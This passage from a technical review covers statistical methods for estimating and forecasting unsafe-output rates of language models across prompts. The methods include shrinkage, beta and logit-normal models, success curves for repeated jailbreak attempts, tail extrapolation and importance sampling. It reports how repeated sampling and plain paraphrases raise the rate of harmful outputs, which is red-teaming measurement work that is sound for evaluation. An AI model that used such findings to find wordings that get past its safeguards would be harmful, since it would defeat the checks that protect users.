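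*Constrained Bayes* still gives one estimate per prompt, but stretches the posterior means away from the group mean until they have the same variance as θ. In the invented dataset, the stretching factor is √(14/10), or 1.18. The estimates for prompts with 0, 1, 3 and 6 unsafe outputs change from 1.4%, 8.6%, 22.9% and 44.3% to 0.8%, 9.2%, 26.1% and 51.5%. Jaffe and colleagues prove that when the common distribution is known, the average squared error of such estimates is at most twice the lowest possible and never higher than that of an unbiased estimate such as the raw rate. In the invented dataset, stretching raises this error only from 0.0027 to 0.0029.

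The stretched estimates have the right variance, but their distribution still has the wrong shape. All 152 prompts with no unsafe output get the same estimate of 0.8%, so the plot shows them as a single tall bar, although their true values range from practically zero to several percent.

*Triple-goal* estimates are designed to match the whole distribution of true values. Shen and Louis (1998), in *Triple-goal estimates in two-stage hierarchical models*, wanted a single set of estimates that would give good ranks, a good histogram and good individual values, since posterior means can do poorly on the first two. Their method estimates the distribution of the true values, takes as many evenly spaced quantiles from it as there are units, and assigns them to the units in order of expected rank, with the highest value going to the unit with the highest expected rank. Lockwood's R function *triple_goal*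 reports these estimates alongside posterior means and constrained Bayes estimates.

With only ten outputs per prompt, 152 prompts are tied with no unsafe output, but triple-goal estimation would give them different values, from practically zero to about 5.5%. These differences would be arbitrary, even though the histogram would look right. The method is therefore better suited to prompt regions with many outputs each, where ties are rare.

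### Protecting the extreme prompts

Efron and Morris proposed *limited translation*, which shrinks estimates as usual but caps how far any estimate can move from its raw value. For the 18 baseball players, the cap they chose reduced the worst possible expected error for one player from 4.60 to 1.52 times that of the raw average, and kept 80% of the overall gain. Clemente's estimate rose from .290 under full shrinkage to .351, close to his later average. The cap hurt the estimate for Thurman Munson, who began at .178 and then hit .316. Full shrinkage raised his estimate to .244, but the capped version raised it only to .218. A cap reduces error for units that really are exceptional, but leaves more error in the estimates of those that were just lucky or unlucky.

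The next table compares the methods on the invented dataset. In the last row, shrinkage moves a raw rate by at most five percentage points.

| Estimate | Average squared error | Squared error at θ = 60% | Squared error if the prompt always fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | 0.0038 | 0.024 | 0 |
| Posterior mean | 0.0027 | 0.037 | 0.074 |
| Constrained Bayes | 0.0029 | 0.024 | 0.022 |
| Capped at five points | 0.0030 | 0.026 | 0.0025 |

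The cap keeps almost three quarters of the average gain and nearly eliminates the error for a prompt that always fails. The constrained estimates do slightly better on average and at θ = 60%. Either method is a reasonable default if the evaluator has to publish one number per prompt and worries about underestimating the worst ones.

A common distribution with a heavier upper tail reduces shrinkage for high raw rates, where shrinkage does the most damage. The beta distribution pulls every raw rate the same fraction of the way towards the mean. Suppose that 99% of prompts follow Beta(0.2, 3.8) and the other 1% have θ distributed uniformly from 0 to 1. The estimate for a prompt with nine unsafe outputs in ten would then rise from 66% to 77%, while the estimate for a prompt with one in ten would change by less than 0.1 percentage points. But very few prompts provide information about the tail,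 so its size and shape depend largely on the analyst's assumptions. Paddock, Ridgeway and colleagues (2006), in *Flexible Distributions for Triple-Goal Estimates in Two-Stage Hierarchical Models*, combined flexible distributions of this kind with Shen and Louis's method. They acknowledge that no single estimate can be optimal for all three goals.

### Shrinking towards a prompt's own kind

Shrinkage does less harm if the target is closer to the truth. The model can predict a mean for each prompt from features such as topic or language, instead of using one mean for all prompts. In *Optimal Shrinkage Estimation in Heteroscedastic Hierarchical Linear Models*, Kou and Yang (2022) study estimates that shrink towards a regression prediction, in settings where some units have noisier data than others. They choose the amount of shrinkage by minimizing an estimate of the squared error, and prove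 that the result is optimal within its class as the number of units grows.

Suppose 160 of the 200 prompts belong to a topic with an average θ of 2% and the other 40 to a topic with an average of 17%. The overall mean is still 5%. If the overall variance is also unchanged, topic explains over a third of it, and the prior strength within each topic rises from 4 to about 6.4. The estimate for a prompt with no unsafe outputs out of ten is now 0.8% in the first topic and 6.7% in the second. The average squared error of the estimates falls from 0.0027 to 0.0023.

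But features make the estimates worse for dangerous prompts in apparently safe topics. A prompt with θ = 60% in the 2% topic would have an expected estimate of 37%, compared with 44% without the topic information. The low topic mean and the higher prior strength both lower the estimate. An evaluator who uses features to improve accuracy should therefore check prompts whose raw rates are far above what their features predict.

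### When prompts are similar enough to pool

Pooling assumes that prompts are *exchangeable*, which means that the analyst has no reason, before seeing the outputs, to expect one prompt's θ to be higher than another's. Exchangeable prompts can still have very different values of θ. The model estimates how much these values vary and pools less when they vary more.

For example, suppose an evaluator adds 800 harmless prompts with θ practically zero to the 200 in the invented dataset and fits one beta distribution to all 1,000 by matching its mean and variance. The fitted distribution has a mean of 1% and a prior strength of 3.3. A prompt with three unsafe outputs in ten still gets an estimate of about 23%, because the estimate depends mostly on the prompt's own outputs. A prompt with none now gets 0.25%, although the original prompts with no unsafe output have an average θ of 1.4%. The 0.25%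 estimate is about right on average for the 952 such prompts in the combined set, but it is far too low for the original prompts and too high for the added ones. Since the evaluator knows which set each prompt came from, each set should have its own mean.

Prompts on unrelated topics can share a distribution if their risks are similarly distributed. Zeng and colleagues mixed two kinds of logic puzzle on which a model had nearly equal success rates, 13.4% and 14.6%. The best amount of shrinkage was about the same for the mixture as for each kind alone. The benefit fell from 14.7% and 11.8% for the separate kinds to 5.3% for the mixture. But they measured the benefit as a reduction in the noise of the training updates, which also depends on how the two tasks affect the model, so the drop isn't evidence that mixing made the estimated success rates less accurate.

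Data from a dissimilar source can also help if they get a small enough weight. *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation* proves that borrowing from even one arbitrarily biased experiment reduces the expected squared error, as long as the bias is finite and the analyst knows the ideal weight. In practice the analyst has to estimate the weight, and a poor estimate can cancel the gain, so the paper also proposes a version with a hypothesis test as a safeguard. An evaluator with a few prompts in a new language and thousands in English could similarly test whether the new prompts fit the English distribution before relying on it.

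Similar meaning doesn't justify complete pooling of prompts. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups prompts by their embeddings, which are numerical representations of their meaning, and assumes that all prompts in a cluster have the same success probability. This stops near-copies from counting as independent evidence about the average. But the assumption is a poor one for estimating the risk of single prompts, because Angell and colleagues found that plain paraphrases of one request can differ in θ by several orders of magnitude. A safer model treats paraphrases as exchangeable within a request and requests as exchangeable within a topic, and lets θ vary at both levels.

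Kher and colleagues mention another option, a Gaussian process, which would make prompts with similar embeddings likely to have similar risks without forcing them to be equal. It would need extra assumptions about how risk varies with meaning and would make the model much harder to fit.

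## Checking the beta shape and replacing it

A forecast for 1,000 attempts per prompt depends on how many prompts have a θ near zero, and ten outputs per prompt give almost no information about that. The beta-binomial model relies instead on the assumption that θ follows a beta distribution across prompts. An evaluator can test this assumption against the counts, but other distributions often pass the same test and give very different forecasts.

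### Simulating counts from the fitted model

A *predictive check* simulates new datasets from the fitted model and compares them with the original. For the invented dataset, the evaluator draws 200 values of θ from the fitted Beta(0.242, 4.76), draws ten outputs for each, and repeats this thousands of times.

| Unsafe outputs in 10 | Real number of prompts | Average in simulations | Range covering 95% of simulations |
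|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 150 | 138 to 162 |
| 1 | 27 | 26 | 17 to 36 |
| 2 | 11 | 12 | 6 to 18 |
| 3 or 4 | 9 | 9 | 4 to 15 |
| 5 to 9 | 3 | 3 | 0 to 7 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

The real counts are close to the average in every row, partly because α and β were fitted to these same counts. But two parameters can't match every possible table, so a badly wrong shape usually leaves a visible gap in at least one row.

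Suppose that ten of the 200 prompts always fail and the other 190 have failure probabilities that follow Beta(0.2, 3.8). With ten outputs per prompt, the data would have about ten prompts with all ten outputs unsafe and about one with seven to nine unsafe. A beta distribution with the same mean and variance predicts about four prompts with all ten unsafe and eight with seven to nine, because it spreads the always-failing prompts over a range of high failure probabilities. Comparing the observed and predicted counts reveals this mismatch.

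Feng and colleagues tested the beta shape on their twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. They ran a predictive check and a chi-squared test on each combination, then combined the two p-values. A p-value is the chance of a misfit at least as large as the observed one if the model is correct. Nine combinations passed at the 5% level, one was marginal with a p-value of 0.032, and two failed with p-values of 0.007 and below 0.001. They attribute these last three results to borderline p-values or to an unusually large share of requests with raw rates near 0 or 1. The combined p-values are approximate because the method used to combine them assumes the two tests are independent, but both use the same data.

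The test results were only loosely related to forecast accuracy. At 1,000 attempts, the forecast error averaged 1.2 percentage points for the nine combinations that passed and 2.9 for the other three. But the marginal combination had the largest error, 6.1 points, while the two that failed had errors of 0.5 and 2.3.

### Adding a point mass or a second beta

The simplest extension says that a share π of prompts never fail and the rest follow a beta distribution. The success rate after N attempts becomes

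(1 − π) × (1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β))

It levels off at 1 − π instead of rising towards 100%. Feng and colleagues suggest this model for requests that a filter or a hard refusal always stops. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) similarly multiplies its beta-based success curve by a maximum success rate.

A point mass at zero doesn't help with prompts that nearly always fail. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted this model by the method of moments to data with a peak at each end. The model gave a success rate of 55.3% after 100 attempts, but the measured rate in the same data was 67.0%, so they drew no conclusions from its forecasts for more attempts.

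A *mixture of betas* can represent both peaks. Each component h has a weight w and its own α and β, and the success rate after N attempts is

1 − Σ wₕ × B(αₕ, βₕ + N) / B(αₕ, βₕ)

Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, tested such mixtures on 104 combinations of a model and a mathematics or science benchmark, with 80 recorded trials per question. They fitted mixtures of one to four components to a few of the trials and compared the forecasts with estimates from all 80. With five trials per question, their forecasts for 60 attempts had about a tenth to a half of the error of forecasts from raw rates. But on a benchmark with only 30 questions, the confidence intervals were 25 to 30 points wide.

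The extra components were seldom the reason for this success. Tironi and colleagues chose the number of components with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes a model for each added parameter. This led to a single beta in 95% of the fits, but that doesn't show that a single beta was correct. A second component adds three parameters, and with 200 prompts, BIC favors adding them only if they make the data about 2,800 times more probable. Tironi and colleagues acknowledge that BIC may not be the best criterion.

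Another variant lets the beta distribution end at a maximum below 1. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* found such a limit essential for a good fit, because the highest success probability in most of its datasets was far below 1, such as 0.01 or 0.1. Kazdan and colleagues found that the limit didn't improve forecasts. These findings are compatible because the limit changes the upper end of the distribution, while long forecasts depend on the lower end.

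### Log-odds and nonparametric models

The *logit-normal* model assumes that the log-odds of θ, log(θ / (1 − θ)), follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Like the beta, it has two parameters, but it implies far fewer prompts with extremely small θ. Its success rate after N attempts has no simple formula, so it has to be computed numerically, by averaging 1 − (1 − θ)^N over the normal distribution of the log-odds. When θ is small, the log-odds nearly equal log θ, so this model behaves much like the log-normal one that Biroli uses.

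*Nonparametric maximum likelihood*, the method that Vinayak and colleagues studied, fits the counts as closely as possible without assuming a shape. The solution is a few separate values of θ, each with a weight, and it needs no more values than there are distinct counts, which is seven in the invented dataset. This describes 200 prompts crudely, and long forecasts depend heavily on the lowest value. Bradley Efron's *deconvolution* method gives a smoother estimate by describing the logarithm of the density with a flexible curve that has a few parameters, and penalizing extreme curves. The smoothing makes the estimate more stable, but near zero, where data are missing, the estimate relies on another assumption.

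| Distribution of θ | Free parameters | What the data must contain | Success rate after very many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | 2 | At least two outputs per prompt | Approaches 100%, at a speed set by α |
| Point mass at zero plus beta | 3 | Enough outputs for most low-risk prompts to fail at least once | Levels off at 1 − π |
| Two betas | 5 | At least five outputs per prompt, and many prompts of each kind | Approaches 100%, at a speed set by the smaller α |
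| Logit-normal | 2 | At least two outputs per prompt | Approaches 100% faster than any beta |
| Nonparametric | Many | Many prompts with many outputs each | Depends on the lowest values, which the counts barely determine |

With n outputs per prompt, we can learn only n moments of the distribution, which sets the minimum numbers of outputs. These minimums are enough to identify the parameters in principle, but estimating them precisely takes many more outputs.

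### Three models that fit the same counts

The next table compares three models of the invented dataset. The first is the fitted beta. The second gives 42% of prompts a risk of exactly zero and draws the risks of the rest from a Beta(0.6, 6.5) distribution. The third is a logit-normal with μ = −4.3 and σ = 1.84, which is close to the best-fitting logit-normal.

| | Real data | Beta | Point mass plus beta | Logit-normal |
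|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with 0 unsafe in 10 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| With 1 | 27 | 26 | 25 | 29 |
| With 2 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 10 |
| With 3 or 4 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| With 5 or more | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Success rate after 100 attempts | – | 54% | 47% | 64% |
| After 1,000 attempts | – | 73% | 55% | 93% |
| After 10,000 attempts | – | 85% | 57% | over 99% |
| Prompts with θ below 0.0001 | – | 34 | 86 | 1 |

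The counts are only 1.2 times as probable under the beta as under the point-mass model, and about twice as probable as under the logit-normal. No reasonable test would reject any of the three. Yet their forecasts for 1,000 attempts range from 55% to 93%, because the models differ in how many prompts they give a tiny θ (last row). Ten outputs per prompt are too few to tell those prompts apart.

Even a much larger point mass is compatible with the data. If 62% of prompts never fail and the rest follow Beta(2, 13.7), the fit still passes at the usual 5% level, and the success rate can never exceed 38%.

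The choice of shape matters much less for estimates of single prompts. Under all three models in the table, a prompt with no unsafe outputs out of ten gets an estimate between 1.5% and 1.8%, and a prompt with three gets 21% or 22%. An evaluator who needs only these estimates can use the beta without much worry.

### Zero or one in 10,000

A prompt with θ = 0.0001 gives ten safe outputs 99.9% of the time, and a prompt with θ = 0 always does. Having many such prompts hardly helps to tell the two values apart. If 85 of the 200 prompts have θ = 0.0001, there is a 92% chance that all 850 of their outputs are safe, as they would be if θ were 0. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* states more generally that an evaluator with n samples per prompt can't resolve probabilities between zero and 1/n and knows only how many prompts fall in that range.

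The difference matters in a long campaign, because a prompt with θ = 0.0001 has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 attempts. The evaluator needs about 30,000 outputs from such a prompt to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Spreading those outputs over the 85 prompts, about 350 each, would test whether the whole group is at zero, but not whether any particular prompt is. The judge would also have to be extremely reliable, because a rate of one false flag per 10,000 safe outputs looks the same as θ = 0.0001.

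The best reason to include a point mass at zero is therefore knowledge of how the system works. A fixed filter that blocks a request before it reaches the model can make θ exactly zero. Refusals alone can't make θ zero if the model samples from its whole vocabulary, because every possible text then has some probability. Without such a reason, it is better to read a fitted π as the share of prompts too safe to measure at the current sample size.

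### Holding out prompts and later outputs

An evaluator can compare models by fitting each one to some of the prompts and calculating the probability it assigns to the counts for the rest. This guards against models with too many parameters, which fit the quirks of one set of prompts. But it barely distinguishes models that predict nearly the same distribution of counts. If the fitted beta were correct, an evaluator would typically need about 4,000 new prompts, or 40,000 outputs, for the evidence to favor it over the point-mass model by 20 to 1.

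Holding out later outputs tests the forecast more directly. The evaluator fits the models to the first ten outputs per prompt, then samples 90 more from each of the 150 prompts that have not yet failed. The beta predicts that about 57 of these prompts will fail at least once in the new outputs, the point-mass model about 44, and the logit-normal about 79. These counts would vary by about six by chance. The test takes at most 13,500 outputs, and fewer if the evaluator stops sampling each prompt at its first failure. It would clearly distinguish the logit-normal from the other two models and give moderate evidence for choosing between those two.

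Published tests have withheld many more outputs for checking forecasts. Kazdan and colleagues forecast from about one to 100 samples per problem and checked the results against 10,000 withheld samples for each. Biroli also held out prompts, fitting the models to a random half of the 400 prompts and forecasting the other half. With the stricter sets of safety labels, the log-normal forecasts of the share of prompts still unbroken were off by factors of 1.05 to 1.17, compared with 1.3 to 1.6 for the beta. This is good evidence for the log-normal shape on the two small Qwen models in that test, but it may not carry over to other models or attacks.

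### The dispute over the power law

Under a beta distribution, the share of prompts that have not yet succeeded eventually falls as N^(−α), a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* proves that, under mild conditions, the success curve follows a power law exactly when the density of θ near zero does. The paper found such densities for most of the models it examined. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Every harmful prompt succeeded against it within the sampling budget, so there was no group of very resistant prompts to slow the curve, and its success rate rose faster than a power law.

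Biroli argues that a power law with a fixed exponent is wrong more generally. On a graph with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line whose steepness is the exponent. In Biroli's data, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off. A log-normal distribution predicts this rise.

At the very end, the curve falls exponentially because only the most resistant prompt is left. When Biroli repeated the calculation on random subsets of the prompts, this final fall started later in larger subsets. This suggests that the fall, unlike the steady steepening before it, is an effect of the finite dataset.

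False flags could also produce a steepening curve, because they give harmless outputs a small chance of counting as failures, which leaves few prompts with a measured θ near zero. In a human audit of one model's outputs, only 14% of the main judge's flags were correct. But the log-normal model also forecast better with a stricter judge, whose flags were correct 79% of the time, and when both judges had to agree, so false flags are unlikely to explain the whole result.

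Over short ranges the dispute makes little difference. On one of the two Qwen models, beta and log-normal fits to the first 100 attempts were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. Longer forecasts are riskier because, as Kazdan and colleagues point out, a term that is negligible at first can dominate later. For example, suppose the share of prompts still unbroken after N attempts is 0.95 × N^(−0.8) + 0.05 × N^(−0.1). The first term makes up 79% of that share after ten attempts but 13% after 1,000. An evaluator who fits one power law to the early attempts would mostly measure the 0.8 exponent, and would expect far fewer prompts to survive than actually do. A forecast well beyond the observed number of attempts should therefore include results from at least one other shape that fits the same counts.

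## Estimating probabilities too small to observe

When a prompt has produced no unsafe outputs in n tries, the beta-binomial estimate of its θ is α / (α + β + n). More safe outputs lower the estimate by raising n, but α comes entirely from the common distribution. After 1,000 safe outputs, the estimate would be about 0.02% with α = 0.2 and 0.04% with α = 0.4. We can't tell from these outputs which α is right, because they only rule out high values of θ.

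The three models that fit the invented dataset about equally well therefore give different probabilities that a prompt's risk is very low. If none of a prompt's ten outputs was unsafe, the probability that its θ is below 0.0001 is 23% under the beta model, 57% under the model with a point mass at zero, and less than 1% under the logit-normal model.

Researchers have added information about small probabilities by extrapolating from the riskiest prompts tested, sampling from a model that misbehaves more often, or learning from other prompts how many outputs usually come before the first unsafe one.

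### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues forecast how high θ will be for the riskiest prompts in a large deployment, using only a small test set. They first convert each prompt's θ to a score:

score = −log(−log θ)

The score is −2.6 when θ is one in a million, −1.5 when it is 1%, 0.4 when it is 50% and 4.6 when it is 99%. It has no upper or lower limit, so any extrapolated score converts back to a valid probability.

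The method assumes that, among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above a threshold falls linearly as the threshold rises. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts this for many distributions. The evaluator fits a line to the ten highest scores by least squares and extends it to higher scores. If the line has slope a < 0 and intercept b, one prompt in n scores above −(log n + b) / a.

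Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, n, multiplies −log θ for the riskiest prompt by the same factor. For example, suppose that among 1,000 tested prompts, one in 100 has θ above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has θ above 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ θ falls from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. Another tenfold increase would reduce it to 2.67, so the riskiest prompt in 10,000 would have a θ of about 0.2%.

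| Prompts in deployment | Forecast θ of the riskiest prompt | Chance of any unsafe output, with one output per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | 74% |

The last column combines the risks of all the prompts, so it can be high even when no single prompt is very risky. The same line gives the share of prompts above a chosen threshold. Here, about one prompt in 2.6 million would have θ above 10%.

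Jones and colleagues tested these three forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of these requests and forecast the highest θ among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base versions. The line's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for a log-normal model. The line underestimated the highest θ in 34% of cases and the log-normal model in 72%.

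That log-normal model fits a normal distribution to all the scores, so the typical prompts largely determine its forecast for the extreme ones. (In Biroli's model, by contrast, θ itself is log-normal.) The log-normal model did worst relative to the line when forecasting the share of prompts above a threshold, with an average error of 3.7 orders of magnitude against the line's 0.8. A larger test set improved the line's forecasts much more than the log-normal model's. The line's error for the highest θ fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 requests to 1.3 with 1,000.

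Most of these tests used the probability that the model would write one specific sentence containing the harmful information, or a keyword within it, as a proxy for the chance of an unsafe output. This probability takes a single pass through the model to compute. A real answer can give the same information in many other words, so the probability of the specific sentence misses most of the ways to fail. The keyword's probability is higher, but it is conditional on the model having already written the sentence up to that word. These tests show that the tails of such proxies can be extrapolated, which is weaker evidence about the tail of θ than tests on unsafe outputs would be.

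A smaller test came closer to measuring θ directly. The researchers drew 100 to 500 outputs per request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the keyword. Forecasts of the highest θ were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5, compared with 0.47 for assuming that no request would exceed the highest rate in the test set. This test was easier because the forecasts covered at most 10,000 requests and many of the highest rates were large, which limits how big an error can be on a logarithmic scale.

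An evaluator with only ten outputs per prompt can't use this method directly. Some of the highest raw rates are high partly by chance, as shrinkage of the top counts in the invented dataset shows, so a line through them would start too high. Fresh outputs from the apparent top prompts would correct this. Jones and colleagues suggest a way to generate fewer outputs, which is to stop early on prompts that are unlikely to be among the top ten.

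### When the line misses

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic in the WildChat collection. They scored each prompt using the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a line fitted to 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for the highest-scoring of 2,050 other prompts.

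They trace the errors to three sources. Chance variation in the top scores tends to make the fitted line too steep and the forecast too high, which is consistent with Jones and colleagues' finding that only 34% of forecasts were underestimates. Curvature in the true tail can push the forecast either way. The third and most dangerous source is a rare kind of prompt that appears in deployment but not in the test set. If one prompt in a hundred million is of this kind, a test of a million will probably include none, while a deployment of ten billion will include about a hundred. The ten highest test scores then describe only ordinary prompts, so no curve fitted to them can reveal the rare ones.

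Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose fine-tuning the model until its tail is easier to forecast. This reduced the squared error about 60-fold in a test where models had to keep a password secret. An evaluator who can't change the model can reduce the problem by deliberately including rare kinds of prompt and fitting a separate line to each.

### Sampling from a model that misbehaves more often

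*Importance sampling* estimates θ for one prompt by drawing outputs from a different model, the *proposal model*, that gives unsafe outputs more often. Each unsafe output then counts for less, in proportion to how much likelier the proposal made it. Let p(x) be the probability that the target model writes output x, q(x) the probability that the proposal does, and h(x) the judge's label, 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. Then

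θ = Σ p(x) × h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

The second sum is an average over outputs from the proposal. To estimate it, the evaluator draws n outputs from the proposal, weights each by p(x) / q(x), adds up the weights of the unsafe ones and divides by n. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every unsafe output that the target can.

Suppose a prompt has θ = 0.0001 and its unsafe outputs take two forms.

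| Output | Probability under the target | Probability under the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, form A | 0.00009 | 0.30 | 0.0003 |
| Unsafe, form B | 0.00001 | 0.10 | 0.0001 |
| Safe | 0.9999 | 0.60 | 1.67 |

Among 500 outputs from the proposal, about 150 have form A and 50 have form B. The estimate is (150 × 0.0003 + 50 × 0.0001) / 500 = 0.0001, with a standard error of 6% of the estimate. A sample of 500 outputs from the target would contain no unsafe outputs 95% of the time, and reaching the same 6% standard error would take about 2.8 million outputs.

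In practice, the savings are far smaller because the weights vary much more. Angell and colleagues used a modified version of the target model as the proposal and kept it close enough to the original to limit this variation. On harmful requests, and on ordinary questions that can lead a model to flatter the user or invent facts, they needed 10 to 20 times fewer outputs than direct sampling. About 500 outputs were enough to estimate probabilities around 0.0001.

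They checked the estimates against 10,000 direct samples per request and left out requests with no harmful output in those samples, so the agreement supports estimates down to roughly 0.0001. They also report values as low as 5 × 10⁻¹² for single requests, which 10,000 samples are too few to confirm.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tested much rarer events, with probabilities down to about 10⁻⁹ that they could establish independently. Using 128 outputs per estimate from the small model GPT-2, they typically got 95% of estimates for events below 10⁻⁷ within 1.2 orders of magnitude of the truth, which is good accuracy at such low probabilities. But to check their estimates, they had to use events simpler to define than harmfulness, such as certain tokens appearing in the text.

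### How importance sampling fails

A proposal can miss one form of misbehavior. If the example had a third unsafe form, with probability 0.0001 under the target but only 0.00001 under the proposal, the true θ would be 0.0002. In 99.5% of runs with 500 outputs, the new form would never appear and the estimate would stay near 0.0001, half the true value. In the other runs, it would appear with a weight of 10, and the estimate would be about 100 times too high. The average over many runs would still be correct, but an evaluator with one run would almost always get a low estimate, with a small standard error that makes it look reliable.

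Long outputs make the weights less stable. A weight is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences between the models multiply. If the proposal makes each of 200 tokens 5% more probable, the output's weight falls by a factor of about 17,000.

Judge errors also become more damaging. In the example, a safe output has a weight of 1.67, so if the judge wrongly flags one of the 500 outputs, the estimate rises by 0.0033, or 33 times the true θ. People should therefore read the flagged outputs with the largest weights before anyone relies on an estimate.

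*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) retested the method of Angell and colleagues on three kinds of harmful request with Llama-3.1-8B. With 1,024 outputs per estimate, the average of five runs was off by 31%, 44% and 129%. The true probabilities were between 0.25% and 3.8%, high enough for direct sampling to do better with the same number of outputs. The proposal was also weak, since only 2.3% of its outputs on disinformation requests were unsafe, slightly less than the target's 2.6%. The retest is good evidence that results depend on the proposal, but it provides little evidence about how a well-chosen one performs on rarer outputs.

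Liu and colleagues propose an alternative that needs no second model. It generates many answers in parallel from the target model, pausing at intervals to copy partial answers that belong to rare but promising groups and drop some of the common ones. Adjusting the answers' weights after each step keeps the estimate correct on average. The method's errors on the three kinds of request were 14%, 16% and 26%.

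This method also handles a change in the definition of unsafe better. In a test with a small story-writing model, the researchers widened the definition after sampling and reused the old outputs. Importance sampling then underestimated the new probability by 58%, because its proposal had concentrated on the old kind of failure. The new method was off by 1% to 14%, depending on how it grouped the partial answers. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that changes sampled texts step by step towards rare ones, but in the comparison by Yang and colleagues it found no events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵.

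### From tested requests to new ones

Estimates that take less compute let Angell and colleagues measure many wordings of the same request. The large effects of plain paraphrasing described earlier also appeared under direct sampling. For 100 requests, they drew 100 outputs from the original wording and 100 from the paraphrase with the highest estimated risk under importance sampling. The share of requests with at least one harmful output rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the paraphrase for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. Chance errors in the first estimates can't explain these increases, because the comparison used new outputs.

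They then used the estimates to forecast the worst of n new prompts. If F is the share of tested prompts with θ at or below a threshold, the chance that at least one new prompt exceeds it is

1 − F^n

If 1% of tested prompts exceed the threshold, for example, the chance that at least one of 100 new prompts will exceed it is 63%. Angell and colleagues put 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases in a test set and used it to forecast the rest accurately. But they split the paraphrases at random, and with 25 per request, nearly every request had paraphrases in both sets. Their result therefore shows that the forecast works for new wordings of familiar requests. It may do worse on new requests, and without an extrapolated tail it assigns zero probability to values above the highest one tested.

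### Lower bounds on the time to the first unsafe output

An evaluator may only need to know how many outputs a prompt is likely to give before the first unsafe one. If θ is 1% and the outputs are independent, the first ten are all safe 90% of the time, so 11 is a 90% lower bound on the position of the first unsafe output. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* estimates such bounds without estimating θ.

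The paper borrows from survival analysis, which medical researchers use when a trial ends before every patient has had the event under study. A prompt with ten safe outputs is like a patient who was still alive when the trial ended. The time of its first failure is *censored*, meaning the evaluator knows only that it comes after the tenth output.

The evaluator first trains a model to predict from a prompt's text how soon it will fail. The evaluator then checks the predictions on separate prompts, raising the lower bounds on time to failure until more than an estimated 10% of prompts would fail before their bounds. To save outputs, the evaluator tests only a random selection of these prompts and weights each one by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a prompt with a 50% chance counts twice. The number of outputs for each prompt can depend on its text but not on the outputs seen so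 far, a restriction that the beta-binomial likelihood doesn't have.

The guarantee covers new prompts drawn independently from the same population. With high confidence, about 90% of them will produce no unsafe output before reaching their bound. The guarantee holds even if successive outputs to a prompt depend on one another, and even if the prediction model is poor, though the bounds are then less useful. After a correction for the limited number of calibration prompts, the guaranteed share with 20,000 such prompts and 95% confidence is about 87% if the evaluator tests every prompt, and about 72% if some had only a one-in-ten chance of being selected for testing.

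Actual results were closer to the target. In a test on 99,442 sentence openings with Llama 3.2 1B, about 90% of prompts reached their bounds at every budget tried. An automatic classifier labeled the outputs, so the result applies to its labels, not to human labels. The experiment used about 30 million outputs, most for training the prediction model. Once that model is trained, computing a bound for a new prompt requires no outputs.

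The 90% guarantee holds on average over prompts and may fail badly for a particular group. If 5% of prompts fail on the first try and the rest never do, a bound of 1,000 for every prompt satisfies the guarantee but is wrong for all of the 5% that fail. According to the paper, the guarantee doesn't carry over to prompts selected for their high or low bounds. An operator who removes safety checks from the prompts with the highest bounds has no assurance that 90% of those prompts will reach their bounds without failing.

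### Choosing between the methods

| | Extrapolation | Importance sampling | Calibrated bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Risk of the riskiest prompts in a larger set | θ for one prompt | Number of outputs before the first failure |
| Access needed | Outputs, or token probabilities for set texts | Usually the model's weights | Outputs only |
| Main assumption | The tail continues in a straight line | The proposal covers every important way of failing | New prompts come from the same population |
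| Typical failure | Misses rare kinds of prompt | Misses rare kinds of output | Wrong for risky groups of prompts |

An outside evaluator who can see only a model's outputs usually can't use importance sampling. For that situation, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, define a series of increasingly severe outcomes and estimate the chance of reaching each one from the one before. Three steps with a 10% chance each and a last one with 30% would give a probability of 0.03%. As few as 200 outputs were enough, even for commercial models. But the method needs a graded measure of severity, and the researchers tested it on excessive length and repetition, not harmful content. They also used artificial prompts generated from another model's vocabulary, and they say the resulting probabilities don't estimate how often the behavior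 occurs in deployment.

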